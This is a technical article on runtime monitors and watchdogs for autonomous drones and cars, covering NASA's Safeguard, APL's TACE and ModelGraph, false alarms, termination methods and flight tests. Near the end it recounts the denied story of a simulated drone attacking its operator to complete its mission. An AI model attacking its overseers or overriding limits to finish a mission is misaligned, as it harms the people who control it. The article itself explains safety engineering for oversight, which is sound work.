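*SAFEGUARD*, a 2017 progress paper by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes flights with an eight-rotor drone on the Langley campus, often close to buildings to degrade the satellite signal. In one series, the team left Safeguard's outputs unconnected and flew the drone repeatedly across the edge of a rectangular area. They found no false alarms and no missed detections, and the warnings came further from the edge when the drone approached faster. They do not say how many crossings the series included, so the result gives no useful upper limit on the error rate.

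In another test, the drone flew along a street at 8 metres a second towards a no-fly zone over a junction. Safeguard's warning triggered a "bounce", in which the drone stopped and backed away. The drone then approached twice more at lower speeds, and each time it got closer to the zone before the warning. Young and colleagues then simulated an autopilot failure, so that the drone ignored the warning. Safeguard sent the termination signal, which the researchers had connected to an automatic landing to save the aircraft, and the drone stayed out of the zone.

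Geuther and colleagues did cut motor power. They were preparing for a competition in which small companies would fly drones carrying Safeguard over a 50-by-50-metre area that came within about 27 metres of the hard boundary. They first flew eight tests in which the termination signal lit a lamp or cut a wire that carried no motor power, then armed the cutter on two drones.

The planned test on one drone, a Tarot X6, turned into a real emergency. When the operator switched to automatic flight, the drone surged upwards, went into a landing failsafe and drifted with the wind towards the western boundary. The safety pilot was trying to regain control when Safeguard cut the motors, and the drone crashed inside the boundary. The other drone, a DJI S1000, flew towards the boundary as planned, lost power and fell into a net.

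Both drones travelled further than predicted for a simple fall, the Tarot by 6.1 metres and the DJI by 3.1 metres. Geuther and colleagues attribute the difference to wind, drag and lift from propellers that were still slowing down. After adjusting both falls to a height of 30 metres, they estimated an extra 0.57 metres for each knot of wind. At the competition's 15-knot limit this comes to 8.6 metres, so they chose a buffer of 10 metres. The 8.6-metre estimate extrapolates from two falls in winds of about 6 and 8 knots. A separate prediction tool gave similar distances, but Geuther and colleagues had tuned it to the same two falls.

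The whole campaign covered 48 flights and four hours in the air. Even if Safeguard had raised no false terminations, that would be too little flight time to rule out a rate of one every 80 minutes at 95% confidence. The monitor's performance also depended heavily on its installation. Moving the satellite antennas from a lower tray to the top of the drone, where they had a clear view of the sky, greatly reduced errors in position and altitude.

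Testing the boundary calculation is easier because it needs no aircraft. One of Safeguard's methods, ray casting, draws a line from the drone's position out to infinity and counts how many edges of the area it crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* (Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, 2018) explains that NASA proved many of the core functions correct with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The proofs assume numbers of unlimited precision, but a computer rounds them, so the team also compared the code with the specification at 200 points for each of 500 shapes and checked that any disagreement occurred only very close to an edge. The team acknowledges that a complete proof, from requirements to running code, is still not feasible.

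### Rules about time

Some limits concern a sequence of events. In the milder arrangement in Johns Hopkins University's patent, the watchdog first gives the drone a chance to correct itself, so it needs a rule about how long to wait. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. One could read:

□(*warning* → ◇[0,3] *clear*)

The box means "at every moment", the arrow means "if, then", and the diamond means "at some moment in the next three seconds". Together they mean that whenever the drone enters the warning zone, it must leave within three seconds. A drone that enters at 10.0 seconds obeys the rule if it leaves at 12.4 and breaks it if it is still there at 13.0. A monitor that waits for a definite violation cannot report one before 13.0 seconds, and at 20 metres a second the drone may have flown 60 metres by then. Designers have to add this waiting time to the margin.

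Two tools developed with NASA turn such rules into monitors. R2U2 can run on a field-programmable gate array, the kind of chip that Sha recommended for the simple controller. For each rule, it can immediately give a provisional answer of true, false or "maybe", then a final answer when the time limit allows. Copilot generates C code that uses a fixed amount of memory, which makes its timing easier to predict. Generating the monitor automatically avoids mistakes in translating a rule into code by hand, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the rule itself, such as an engineer writing five seconds instead of three.

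A monitor also needs data, but engineers often cannot change the vehicle to collect it. In *Monitor Based Oracles for Cyber-Physical System Testing*, Kane, Fuhrman and Koopman (2014) used only messages already sent over a car's internal network. They had little access to the source code, yet their monitor found violations of safety rules in a simulator containing real vehicle hardware and in logs from a prototype vehicle.

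The network messages often did not show the control software's goal, so the researchers had to infer it from limited data. Sudden changes of mode also caused problems. When a cruise-control radar switches from one car ahead to another, for example, the measured gap may jump from 30 to 80 metres. A rule limiting how quickly the gap may change would then raise a false alarm unless the monitor allowed the value time to settle.

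### Simple and learned monitors

A boundary check needs only a position and a list of corners, which is why NASA could prove so much of it correct. But position data alone cannot show that a car is about to hit a pedestrian inside its permitted area. To detect the pedestrian, a monitor needs a camera or laser scanner and software that recognises people, usually a neural network. Engineers cannot verify such a network the way they verify a boundary check. If the monitor shares sensors or training data with the autonomy engine, both may miss the same pedestrian.

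*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows that a monitor can miss faults if its checks are too narrow. The experiments used a faulty planner that could, for instance, skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted zone without driving dangerously. A monitor that checked only the platform's safety had a detection score of 0.00 for these faults. The score for restricted-zone violations was 0.31, the same as with no monitor. Mission success was 0.48 with the monitor and 0.44 without it, a difference well within the stated uncertainty of 0.09. The monitor triggered an average of 2.76 fallbacks, but these did not prevent zone violations. The paper's own monitor, which also predicts whether a command would make the mission's rules impossible to satisfy, improved mission success. The platform-only monitor's failure had little to do with perception, since a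 restricted zone is easy to check for once it is on the list.

Perception failures are harder to detect because they are often silent, meaning that the software misses an object and reports no error. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor called FAME on simulated driving, including a turn into low sun. FAME detected 29 of 31 silent failures (93.5%) and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. These results are good, but the samples are small. With 95% confidence, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 99%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. The paper attributes one miss to a gap in the specification rather than a failure of the monitor, which helps engineers decide what to repair but does not make the miss less dangerous.

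Another approach is to monitor the perception network's internal activations. *TRIM* (2026) summarises the activations of a network that detects objects by laser scanner, and uses them to estimate whether the network is missing an object or is about to. In tests on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, a sequence of frames separated failures from normal operation better than a single frame did. This makes sense, because an object often disappears gradually behind an obstruction. TRIM needs no change to the network it monitors, but it depends on that network completely. If the scanner fails to register a pedestrian, TRIM's input comes from the same incomplete scan.

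Using several different networks reduces this dependence. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) compares the outputs of different perception models and treats disagreement as a sign of error, while a separate monitor looks for unfamiliar objects and behaviour. The initial evaluation was qualitative, with no detection or false-alarm rates, and tested each monitor separately. Comparing outputs also cannot reveal an error that all the models share, such as missing the same pedestrian.

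The published evidence therefore favours using simple and learned monitors together, with a simple check making the final decision on limits such as a boundary or a maximum speed. A learned monitor can slow the car or request help when it detects a possible missed object, but a 93.5% detection rate in simulation is not enough for it to be a pedestrian's only protection.

### False alarms and the F-16

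A monitor that always raises an alarm catches every failure, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. *EvoEye* (2026) compares several monitors on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in simulated traffic such as cars cutting in on a motorway. To compare them fairly, it sets each monitor's alarm threshold to target false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. Even 1% can be far too high on the road. If it applied to each frame at ten frames a second, the monitor would raise about six false alarms a minute.

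Designers can require several suspicious frames in a row before the monitor acts. Requiring three adds a fifth of a second's delay. If errors in different frames were independent, a 1% error rate per frame would fall to one in a million for any three consecutive frames. The actual improvement is smaller because the glare or shadow that causes an error in one frame is usually still there in the next.

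The problem is worse because real failures are rare. Suppose one drive in a thousand contains a silent failure, and a monitor detects 93.5% of failures and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal drives. In a thousand drives it would produce about one correct alarm and ten false ones, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. On a test range, a false alarm may mean a few minutes of circling. With Safeguard it can destroy the drone, and a car that brakes hard on a clear motorway may cause a collision.

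The US Air Force faced this choice with the automatic ground-collision avoidance system it began fielding on the F-16 in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so an early pull-up could spoil an attack or a training run. Pilots call an unnecessary intervention a nuisance, and too many would lead them to switch the system off. The designers therefore gave doing no harm and not impeding the pilot priority over avoiding collisions, and made the system wait until almost the last moment.

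This leaves little room, as a rough calculation shows. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres a second loses 100 metres of height every second. A 5 g pull-up gives about 4 g of upward acceleration once gravity is subtracted, so the flight path curves with a radius of about 1,020 metres, and the aircraft loses about 137 metres before it levels out. If engineers add 100 metres to allow for errors in the terrain map, the system acts one second earlier. A pilot who meant to pull up during that second would find the intervention a nuisance. Without the allowance, the aircraft could crash into a hill 50 metres higher than the map shows.

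The F-16 system can act late because a capable pilot will usually pull up first. Testers have no basis for expecting the same of an experimental autonomy engine, so its watchdog should act earlier, even though this causes more false alarms.

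## Choosing a safe response and checking the watchdog's logic

After the watchdog detects a violation, it must choose which program will fly the drone back to safety. Lowman and Van Besien show several programs that could control the autopilot: the autonomy engine, a path planner that returns the drone to the range, a collision-avoidance program, and any other remediation program that engineers add. A bad choice can be as dangerous as no response. For example, if a drone crosses the boundary near another aircraft, a path planner that takes the shortest way back could fly it into that aircraft.

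### A state machine from spacecraft

The first TACE watchdog chose a safe response with a virtual finite state machine, or VFSM. A finite state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states, such as "testing" or "returning to the range", and rules specify which inputs move it from one state to another. A VFSM adds a layer between the rules and the raw data.

*The Virtual Finite-State Machine Design and Implementation Paradigm* (Flora-Holmquist, Morton and colleagues, 1997) describes how engineers at Lucent Technologies used the method for telephone-exchange software. Its example is a cash machine. When a customer inserts a card, the software stores the condition "card present" in a register, whatever electrical signal or message reported it. An interpreter compares the stored conditions with the rules for the current state, asks for the customer's PIN and starts a timer. It keeps applying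 rules until none fits, then waits for the next input. A drone's software could similarly store an altitude reading of 130 metres as "too high", and engineers could then change the altitude limit without rewriting the rules.

APL adopted state machines after the rules on its spacecraft became hard to follow. According to Cancro's *APL Spacecraft Autonomy* (2010), ACE, a solar observatory launched in 1997, had 64 "if-then" rules. CONTOUR, a comet probe launched in 2002, had 259, some of which could switch others on or off. Later spacecraft had fewer but more complex rules, so testing still took longer. APL's solution was ExecSpec (Executable Specification). Engineers draw the states and transitions as a diagram and upload it to the spacecraft, where a general-purpose interpreter runs it. Scheidt and colleagues used ExecSpec to define TACE's remediations.

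On the drone, the interpreter detects any change in the telemetry, checks whether a transition in the diagram applies, and if so sends the commands attached to that transition.

Lowman and Van Besien found two weaknesses in this design. First, the machine's state depends only on its previous state and recent inputs, so it can stop matching the drone's real condition. If the watchdog starts the path planner and moves to "returning to the range", and the path planner then crashes, the machine stays in that state while the drone flies further away, unless someone has written a rule for that crash.

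The second weakness is that the spacecraft software was designed to respond to at most one fault at a time, but a drone can leave its range and approach another aircraft within seconds. APL had already used priorities on spacecraft, where, according to Cancro, the response to a serious fault could interrupt the response to a lesser one. But a fixed ranking suits a drone poorly, because which of two violations is more urgent depends on distances and speeds that change throughout the flight.

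### ModelGraph

Lowman and Van Besien proposed an experimental replacement called ModelGraph. It is also a diagram of states and transitions, but each state has an explicit condition that is either true or false. A state is active whenever its condition is true, so several can be active at once. The watchdog retests the conditions in each one-second cycle.

Each cycle has three phases. In the sensing phase, the watchdog finds the active states and, if more than one is unsafe, ranks the unsafe ones by urgency. In the targeting phase, it looks for a path through the diagram to the safest state it can reach. In the commanding phase, it sends only the commands for the first transition on that path. It repeats the cycle a second later, so a new violation can change the path during a remediation.

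Their example has six states, whose conditions depend on the drone's position and on which of three programs are switched on. To put numbers to it, let the centre of the range be the origin, and let the range extend *a* metres to the east and west and *b* metres to the north and south. A drone at (*x*, *y*) has violated the boundary if:

|*x*| ≥ *a* or |*y*| ≥ *b*

If another aircraft is at (*u*, *v*) and the minimum distance is *d*, the drone is too close if:

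(*x* − *u*)² + (*y* − *v*)² ≤ *d*²

| State | Position | Autonomy engine | Path planner | Obstacle avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Any | On | Off | Off |
| Boundary violation | Outside the boundary | Any | Any | Any |
| Boundary remediated | Inside the boundary | Off | On | Off |
| Proximity violation | Too close | Any | Any | Any |
| Proximity remediated | Far enough away | Off | Off | On |
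| Loitering | Any | Off | Off | Off |

Explicit conditions reduce drift only as far as they describe what the drone is doing. "Loitering" requires all three programs to be off, whether or not the drone is circling. If the autopilot flew straight on after losing its last source of waypoints, the watchdog would still report that the drone was loitering.

### A boundary violation, step by step

Suppose *a* is 500 metres, *b* is 300 metres, and a drone flying east at 20 metres a second has just reached (510, 0). Since 510 is greater than 500, "boundary violation" becomes active. The autonomy engine is still on, so "testing" is active too. The watchdog finds a path from "boundary violation" through "boundary remediated" and "loitering" to "testing", and sends the commands for the first step, which turn the autonomy engine off and the path planner on. "Testing" is then no longer active.

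The path planner turns the drone around. The turn takes about 11 seconds at a bank of 30 degrees, and the drone crosses back into the range about half a second later. At the next check its position might be (495, 140). Both coordinates are inside the limits and the path planner is on, so "boundary remediated" becomes active. The watchdog then switches the path planner off, which makes "loitering" active. A second later, the watchdog switches the autonomy engine back on.

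The drone has then been back inside the range for only two or three seconds, and it will soon leave again if the autonomy engine is still directing it toward a target beyond the edge. In one of Lowman and Van Besien's simulations, the drone had to enter a second boundary before testing resumed. Placing that boundary well inside the first prevents rapid switching at the edge. Engineers could also require the test director's approval for leaving "loitering".

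### A second violation on the way back

Suppose the drone has almost finished its turn and is at (560, 120) when another aircraft appears at (500, 170). With a minimum distance of 100 metres, the check gives 60² + 50² = 6,100, which is less than 100² = 10,000. The aircraft are about 78 metres apart, so "proximity violation" is active as well as "boundary violation".

The published example omits the formulas for urgency, but time before harm would be a natural measure. If the gap is closing at 20 metres a second, a collision is less than four seconds away, while the drone is already heading back to the range, so the watchdog should switch to obstacle avoidance. If the other aircraft then turns away, the gap stops closing and the boundary becomes the more urgent problem, even though the aircraft are still less than 100 metres apart. This is why ModelGraph recalculates priorities even when the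 same states remain active.

In Lowman and Van Besien's simulation of two violations, a drone avoided other aircraft and then flew back to the middle of the range. They also ran a stress test in which one drone's autonomy engine chased another drone. The two repeatedly crossed the boundary in both directions before the pursued drone got away. The watchdog kept responding but did not resolve the situation. The team doesn't report how many runs succeeded or failed, so the simulations show that the method can work but not how often it does.

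### The drone left adrift

The watchdog had no active state in the early simulation that left an aircraft adrift. A conventional state machine always has a current state, so the fault almost certainly arose in a ModelGraph. If every condition in a ModelGraph is false, the watchdog has no starting point for a path, so it has no command to send.

Lowman and Van Besien do not say which conditions failed, but their six-state example shows how this could happen. When the drone is inside the boundary and far from other aircraft, both violation states are inactive. The three programs can be on or off in eight combinations. Four of these match one of the remaining states, and the other four match none.

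A double violation can lead to one of those four. The commands printed for a proximity violation switch the autonomy engine off and obstacle avoidance on, but they don't switch the path planner off. A drone that was already returning to the range would then have both remediation programs running. Once it was back inside the range and clear of the other aircraft, "boundary remediated" would be false because obstacle avoidance was on, and "proximity remediated" would be false because the path planner was on. "Testing" and "loitering" would also be false. The simulated software may have included commands that the simplified example leaves out, so this may not be the fault the team saw.

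ModelGraph raises an integrity error when no state is active. This improves on a VFSM, which could stay in the wrong state without warning. But the error does not control the aircraft, so engineers would also need a default response, such as sending the autopilot to a fixed loiter point.

### Questions for a solver

Test staff may configure the watchdog differently for each test, which can introduce mistakes. Lowman and Van Besien therefore proposed automatically translating each configuration into logical conditions and checking them with a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. The conditions mix on-off switches with distances, so the solver has to handle both.

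One property they wanted to prove is that at least one state is always active. If *C*₁ to *C*₆ are the conditions for the six states, the solver looks for values that satisfy:

not *C*₁ and not *C*₂ and not *C*₃ and not *C*₄ and not *C*₅ and not *C*₆

If no such values exist, some state is always active. In the example, the solver would find a counterexample in which the drone is at the centre of the range, no other aircraft are nearby, and both remediation programs are on.

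Some counterexamples may be impossible in practice, so engineers can limit the check to combinations that the watchdog's commands could produce. They assume that the programs start in one of the four valid combinations, then check that every transition leads to another valid one. The printed proximity command fails this check when the path planner is already on. Engineers can fix this by making each remediation command set all three switches, so that turning on either obstacle avoidance or the path planner always turns the other off. Every transition in the example then ends in a valid combination. A test begins in "testing", which is valid, so by induction every later combination is valid too.

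The other property is that the watchdog can reach any goal state from any current state. With six states, a path that never repeats a state has at most five transitions. The solver can therefore look for a state that cannot reach a chosen goal, such as "testing", in five or fewer transitions. If an engineer added a "lost link" state and forgot to draw a transition out of it, the solver would return that state as a counterexample.

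Lowman and Van Besien present this as a plan and report no completed proof. They had not yet chosen between the VFSM and ModelGraph, and Lutz and colleagues do not say which one flew on the Lynx.

Flora-Holmquist and colleagues had already tried a similar tool, an automated validator, on three telephone-exchange applications that had passed laboratory testing, and it found bugs in all three. The validator could skip some combinations of states to save memory, so finding no bugs would not have proved that there were none. Cancro reports that a model checker, which searches every state of a model for violations, tested up to one requirement a second on a model of the STEREO spacecraft's autonomy system, whereas human acceptance testing had taken about 14 staff hours per requirement. This comparison overstates the model checker's advantage, because acceptance testing examines the real system.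 Cancro also warns that model checking becomes impractical for large models and cannot replace tests on the spacecraft's hardware.

### What a proof leaves out

A wrong limit can pass both checks. If the range extends 400 metres from its centre and someone sets the limit to 500, some state is still always active and "testing" is still reachable, but the drone can fly 100 metres outside the range before the watchdog reacts. Bad sensor data have the same effect, because the proof covers only the numbers the watchdog receives, which may not match the drone's true position.

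The diagram also contains no model of how the drone flies. It has a transition from "boundary violation" to "boundary remediated", but the drone can complete that transition only by flying back. If its airspeed is 15 metres a second and it faces a headwind of 18, it will drift away from the range at 3 metres a second even if the path planner works correctly. The second property requires only that a path exists, so it also does not rule out the endless boundary crossings that the stress test came close to producing.

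The software on the drone may differ from the model that the solver checked. Sturton, Sinha and colleagues (2013) argue in *Symbolic Software Model Validation* that verification is only as good as the model, so engineers must compare the model with the program it represents. The TACE team planned to rewrite its experimental code in C for flight hardware, and a mistake in the rewrite could bring back a fault that the solver had ruled out.

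Engineers also have to interpret a failed check carefully. *Formal Verification of an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) explains that a counterexample can come from a badly written requirement, an inaccurate model or a real flaw in the design. If engineers assume the model is wrong and adjust it until the counterexample disappears, they may hide a flaw that will appear in flight.

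### Later work on verified switching

Later research has concentrated on whether the backup controller can still save the vehicle at the moment of the switch, which the two TACE properties don't address. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* describes methods for checking a manoeuvre before the car carries it out, including whether a fallback would still be possible afterwards. ModelGraph, by contrast, tests conditions that are already true.

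*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares ways to decide when a Simplex system should switch. Engineers can work out a formula in advance, and using it takes very little computing power during the flight. The 83-metre margin for a drone checked ten times a second is a simple example. Such a formula is only as reliable as the analysis behind it, and it can make the system switch earlier than necessary.

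The alternative is to prove during operation that each new command is safe. Such a proof could let a drone approaching the boundary at an angle fly much closer than 83 metres. But a small on-board computer may not finish the proof in time, and the drone covers another 2 metres for every tenth of a second of delay. Both methods require knowing the backup controller's recovery region. For TACE, that region depends on the autopilot and the remediation programs, so checking the watchdog's diagram alone is not enough to determine it.

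*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that neither verification nor testing before deployment can guarantee that a system with learned components will encounter only behaviour its designers anticipated. It recommends using both to build the runtime monitor, with verification supplying the safety constraints and testing supplying known failures and calibrated thresholds. On a test range, the boundary crossings in the stress test could help engineers decide how far back inside a drone must fly before its autonomy engine regains control.

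An error in the switching logic also affects every vehicle that runs the same software. *GURU* (2026), which applies the Simplex pattern to a hierarchy of software agents, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about common-cause failure is software faults shared by identical copies. If ten drones share a watchdog configuration that lacks the command to switch off the path planner, all ten can end up with no active state.

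## Ending a flight test without destroying the aircraft

After a remediation, the drone is undamaged and circling in a safe place, but its autonomy engine has just broken a limit. Someone has to decide whether that engine should fly the drone again, and the decision has to reach the drone over a radio link that may have failed.

### From the violation to the loiter point

One of the Lynx flights at Edwards followed the usual sequence. Before the flight, the test director set a minimum distance between real aircraft and a remediation for any violation. Lutz and colleagues then sent two drones from the same loiter point to search for a simulated ground vehicle that drove around an oval track. When one drone found the vehicle, it passed the position to the other, which flew towards the vehicle and came too close to the first drone. The watchdog cut off the autonomy engines, and the drones abandoned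 the search and flew to separate loiter points.

The two engines broke the limit by cooperating, which was their task; neither had crashed or lost its way. The drones also needed separate loiter points, because a shared one would have brought them together again. The test director chooses the remediations in advance and so also has to check that the two routes don't cross.

Loitering gives staff time to decide what to do, but only while the battery lasts. Lutz and colleagues describe no time limit on the loiter, so someone on the ground has to watch the battery and land the drone, normally over its own control link. If that link is down too, the drone will circle until the battery runs out, unless staff have included an automatic landing in the remediation.

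### Who can give control back

The watchdog can take control automatically, but the test director must decide when to resume autonomous control. Lowman and Van Besien's simplified ModelGraph example is more permissive because it switches the autonomy engine back on automatically after a brief loiter. In their stress test, one drone chased another back and forth across the boundary. Requiring a human decision to resume would probably have ended the chase at the first loiter.

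The test director can resume the scenario, repeat it under different conditions, move on to another or end the test. In the Lynx example, resuming the scenario unchanged would probably cause the same violation, because both engines still have the target's position and the same reason to fly there. The director can avoid this by giving the simulated vehicle a different route.

In Scheidt and colleagues' design, the test manager receives the state of the drone and of every real and simulated vehicle, while the range safety manager receives the state of the watchdog. The safety manager can therefore see that a remediation is still in progress without following the scenario. The first Aberdeen tests also checked that ground controllers could take direct control of the drone at any time.

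### Why safety messages go first

The radio carries emergency stops, new boundaries and permission to resume, along with a steady stream of sensor data. TACE's radio software sorts this traffic into three queues. It sends safety messages first, then sensor data and telemetry, then reports on its own state. A stop command waits, at most, for the one message the radio is already sending.

The difference can be large on a crowded link. Suppose each telemetry message takes a hundredth of a second to send and 500 of them are waiting. In a single queue, a stop command would wait five seconds, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel 100 metres in that time. With priority, the command would wait a hundredth of a second, and the drone would travel 20 centimetres.

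The software holds unsent messages until the link returns. This is safe for a stop command, but could be dangerous if the director gave permission to resume just before the link failed, because another aircraft might enter the area before the message arrived. Engineers could prevent this by giving each permission an expiry time, which Scheidt and colleagues do not mention. They report laboratory tests in which the link dropped low-priority data so that urgent data arrived on time. The ground record may therefore have gaps during an emergency, unless the drone keeps its own copy.

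The remediation itself may also cause the link to fail. In *Building Trust in Autonomous Systems through an Alternative Test Strategy*, Agte, Santos and Marzolf (2026) report receiving more than 99.99% of the data sent from a test aircraft, with the few gaps tending to occur when the aircraft banked and its body blocked the antenna. A drone also banks when it turns back from a boundary, so it needs its limits, remediations and loiter points on board before take-off so that a break in the link cannot interrupt the turn.

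### GUARDIAN

The Navy's Atlantic Test Range worked with APL to build GUARDIAN, a ground-based operator aid for the range's flight corridor. It combines TACE's boundary software with a Navy system for keeping aircraft apart. The team flew with it from Webster Field, part of the Patuxent River naval air station in Maryland. Lutz and colleagues write that the TACE software "performed admirably", but they do not report how many flights, warnings or missed violations there were.

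GUARDIAN's response time includes the operator's reaction time. If the drone's position takes one second to reach the ground, the operator takes three seconds to react, and the command takes one second to arrive, a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 100 metres before it receives the command. With an on-board watchdog that checks once a second, it would travel at most 20 metres before the watchdog responds. GUARDIAN therefore suits a drone on a planned route with a good link and an attentive operator. It is a poor substitute for an on-board watchdog when the autonomy engine might turn the drone towards the boundary without warning.

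### Hard termination as the backstop

Ranges keep hard termination for vehicles that cannot circle while people confer, such as a missile or a drone with a dead autopilot.

The method of hard termination affects how far away the aircraft or its debris lands. A fixed-wing drone 120 metres up that glides ten metres forward for every metre it descends could travel 1,200 metres if staff only cut the engine. The system would also have to force it down, for example by moving the control surfaces to put it into a spin. A parachute that lowers the drone at 5 metres a second takes 24 seconds, in which a wind of 8 metres a second carries it about 190 metres. If a destruct charge breaks up the drone while it is flying at 20 metres a second, the pieces fall for about five seconds and land within roughly 100 metres, ignoring drag and the force of the blast. The charge gives the smallest landing area of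 the three, but it destroys the drone and scatters debris.

A range that uses both soft and hard termination also needs a margin for each. The hard system should not act until the watchdog has had room to turn the drone around, or it will destroy aircraft that are already on their way back. With the parachute described above, the hard limit would lie 190 metres inside the range edge. The watchdog's limit would lie another 101 metres inside that, which is the margin for a drone flying at 20 metres a second and checked once a second. On a range one kilometre square, this would leave about 17% of the area for flying, compared with 64% for the soft margin alone.

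Traditionally, a safety officer sends the termination command by radio, on a frequency agreed in advance, to a dedicated receiver on the vehicle. This works only within radio range, which is a growing problem for missiles that fly beyond the line of sight. Agte and colleagues tested an autonomous replacement that runs on board and uses software from the US Space Force. The system ends the flight if the vehicle crosses a boundary or loses its satellite-navigation signal for too long, and it disables itself once the vehicle passes a chosen point called a gate.

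On 13 September 2025, Agte and colleagues flew the system on a crewed NASA aircraft, which was deliberately flown across virtual boundaries as a stray missile might cross them. The system issued its termination commands after the crossings and after a simulated loss of satellite navigation, and it switched itself off at the gate. The team says the flight cost less than half as much as similar traditional tests. Because the aircraft carried a crew, the test could cover only detection and the command, not the hardware that would destroy a missile. The team doesn't say how many crossings the aircraft made.

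| System | What triggers the response | Does it work without a radio link? | State of the aircraft afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACE watchdog | On-board software | Yes, for limits it can check on board | Circling, able to resume |
| GUARDIAN | The operator, after a warning | No | Flying under the operator's control |
| Commanded hard termination | A safety officer | No, unless loss of the signal also triggers it | Down, often destroyed |
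| Autonomous hard termination | On-board software | Yes | Down, often destroyed |

### TACE in flight, 2014 to 2023

The published accounts of TACE's flight tests name the aircraft and the kinds of violation, but most say little about the amount of flying.

| Place and date | Aircraft under test | Limits tested | Amount of testing reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aberdeen, 2014 | Procerus Unicorn | Boundary, distance, bank angle | Not given |
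| Aberdeen, 2015 | Procerus Unicorn | The same, with more complex simulated traffic | Not given |
| Edwards, reported in 2018 | Lynx | Boundary, distance, platform limits, lost link | Ten scenarios |
| Edwards, February 2019 | Lynx | Boundary | Three days |
| Edwards, July 2019 | Twelve-foot jet | Boundary | One day |
| Eglin, July 2023 | Osprey MK III | Boundary | Five flights, 2.7 hours |

At Aberdeen, Scheidt and colleagues used a small fixed-wing drone as the aircraft under test. A radio-controlled rotorcraft and a ground vehicle, both with satellite receivers, provided the real traffic. In the 2015 tests, a second fixed-wing drone replaced the rotorcraft. Before the flight, the team wrote down the requirement, procedure and success criteria for each capability. This is good practice because it stops testers from redefining success afterwards. However, their 2015 paper does not give the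 results for each criterion.

The ten Edwards scenarios became progressively harder, with different combinations of violations and more complicated simulated traffic. Lutz and colleagues concluded that TACE had reached technology readiness level 6, which means a prototype has worked in a relevant environment. The scale runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in use. Scheidt and colleagues had hoped to reach level 6 by 2016 and level 8 by 2018.

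A readiness level describes how far development has progressed and doesn't measure how often the system fails. Even ten successes in ten independent trials would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26%. Lutz and colleagues do not say how many times they flew each scenario, or whether the watchdog ever intervened when it shouldn't have.

In the Lynx flights of 26–28 February 2019, TACE turned the drone around as it approached a virtual border, and the autonomy software tracked a simulated ground vehicle without human commands. Thuloweit calls these flights the Edwards test unit's "first autonomy flight test", although Lutz and colleagues had already reported flights at Edwards in 2018. The unit may have counted only the tests it ran itself.

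The jet flight in July 2019 was a much harder test. Edwards Air Force Base puts the jet's speed at about 250 knots, compared with 30 knots for the drone in the earlier test. At a bank of 30 degrees, the jet's turn radius is about 2.9 kilometres, compared with about 42 metres for the drone. Even at 60 degrees, the jet's turn radius would be almost a kilometre. The plan was to let the autonomy fly the jet out of bounds and have TACE take it to a safe point. In its account, the Air Force does not say how far the jet went past the limit or how quickly it came back.

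### What happened at Eglin

The best-known TACE test took place at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in July 2023. *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's news service, describes the test. Human operators launched an Osprey MK III, a seven-foot, 50-pound drone, then handed control to its autonomy software, which the testers had programmed to fly out of the permitted area. Each time the drone was about to cross the boundary, the watchdog disengaged the autonomy and sent the drone to a safe point.

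In the experiment, the autonomy software followed its programming and headed for the boundary every time, and separate watchdog software overrode it. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* describes the override correctly, but it presents the experiment as a test of whether the AI would respect its limits or follow its orders at all costs, and wrongly concludes, "Its AI made the right decision." That conclusion treats the watchdog as part of the AI's judgement.

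The timing may have encouraged this reading. A month earlier, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, an Air Force officer at Eglin, had made headlines with a story about a simulated drone that attacked its operator for blocking its mission. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton then called the story a thought experiment. In the Eglin flights, the drone stayed inside the boundary whether or not the autonomy software respected it, but this could not show whether an AI would obey a rule that conflicted with its mission.

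DVIDS does not report the number of boundary approaches. Fifty successes in a row would still allow a failure rate of almost 6% per approach, and showing a rate below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 successes. A drone programmed to fly at a boundary is also an easier test than many real faults, such as a slow navigation error or an engine that unexpectedly breaks several limits at once.

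Other TACE tests have the same weakness, because the testers provoked the violations. The aircraft were small, and the accounts come from the laboratory that developed TACE or the armed forces that use it. None of the accounts gives a failure rate. The flights are good evidence that the watchdog can take over and bring a drone back, but they don't show how often it would fail.

In August 2025, the Osprey carried another developer's software for the first time, according to DefenseMirror's *U.S.A.F. Tests New Navigation Software on Osprey MK III Drone* (2025). The software was designed to navigate without satellite signals. Flights like this are closer to what engineers build watchdogs for, because the testers did not write the software and may not know how it will fail.

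### Runtime assurance on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA, the modified two-seat F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School, is much faster and has a pilot on board. Its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says that after a trip, things "still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve.

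Engineers had proved the safety trips in the late 1990s and did not change them when they upgraded the aircraft in 2022 to carry machine-learning software. The teams changed the software under test constantly, making more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights in less than a year, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The work led to mock dogfights in which the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from meeting, so a human override alone would have been of little use.

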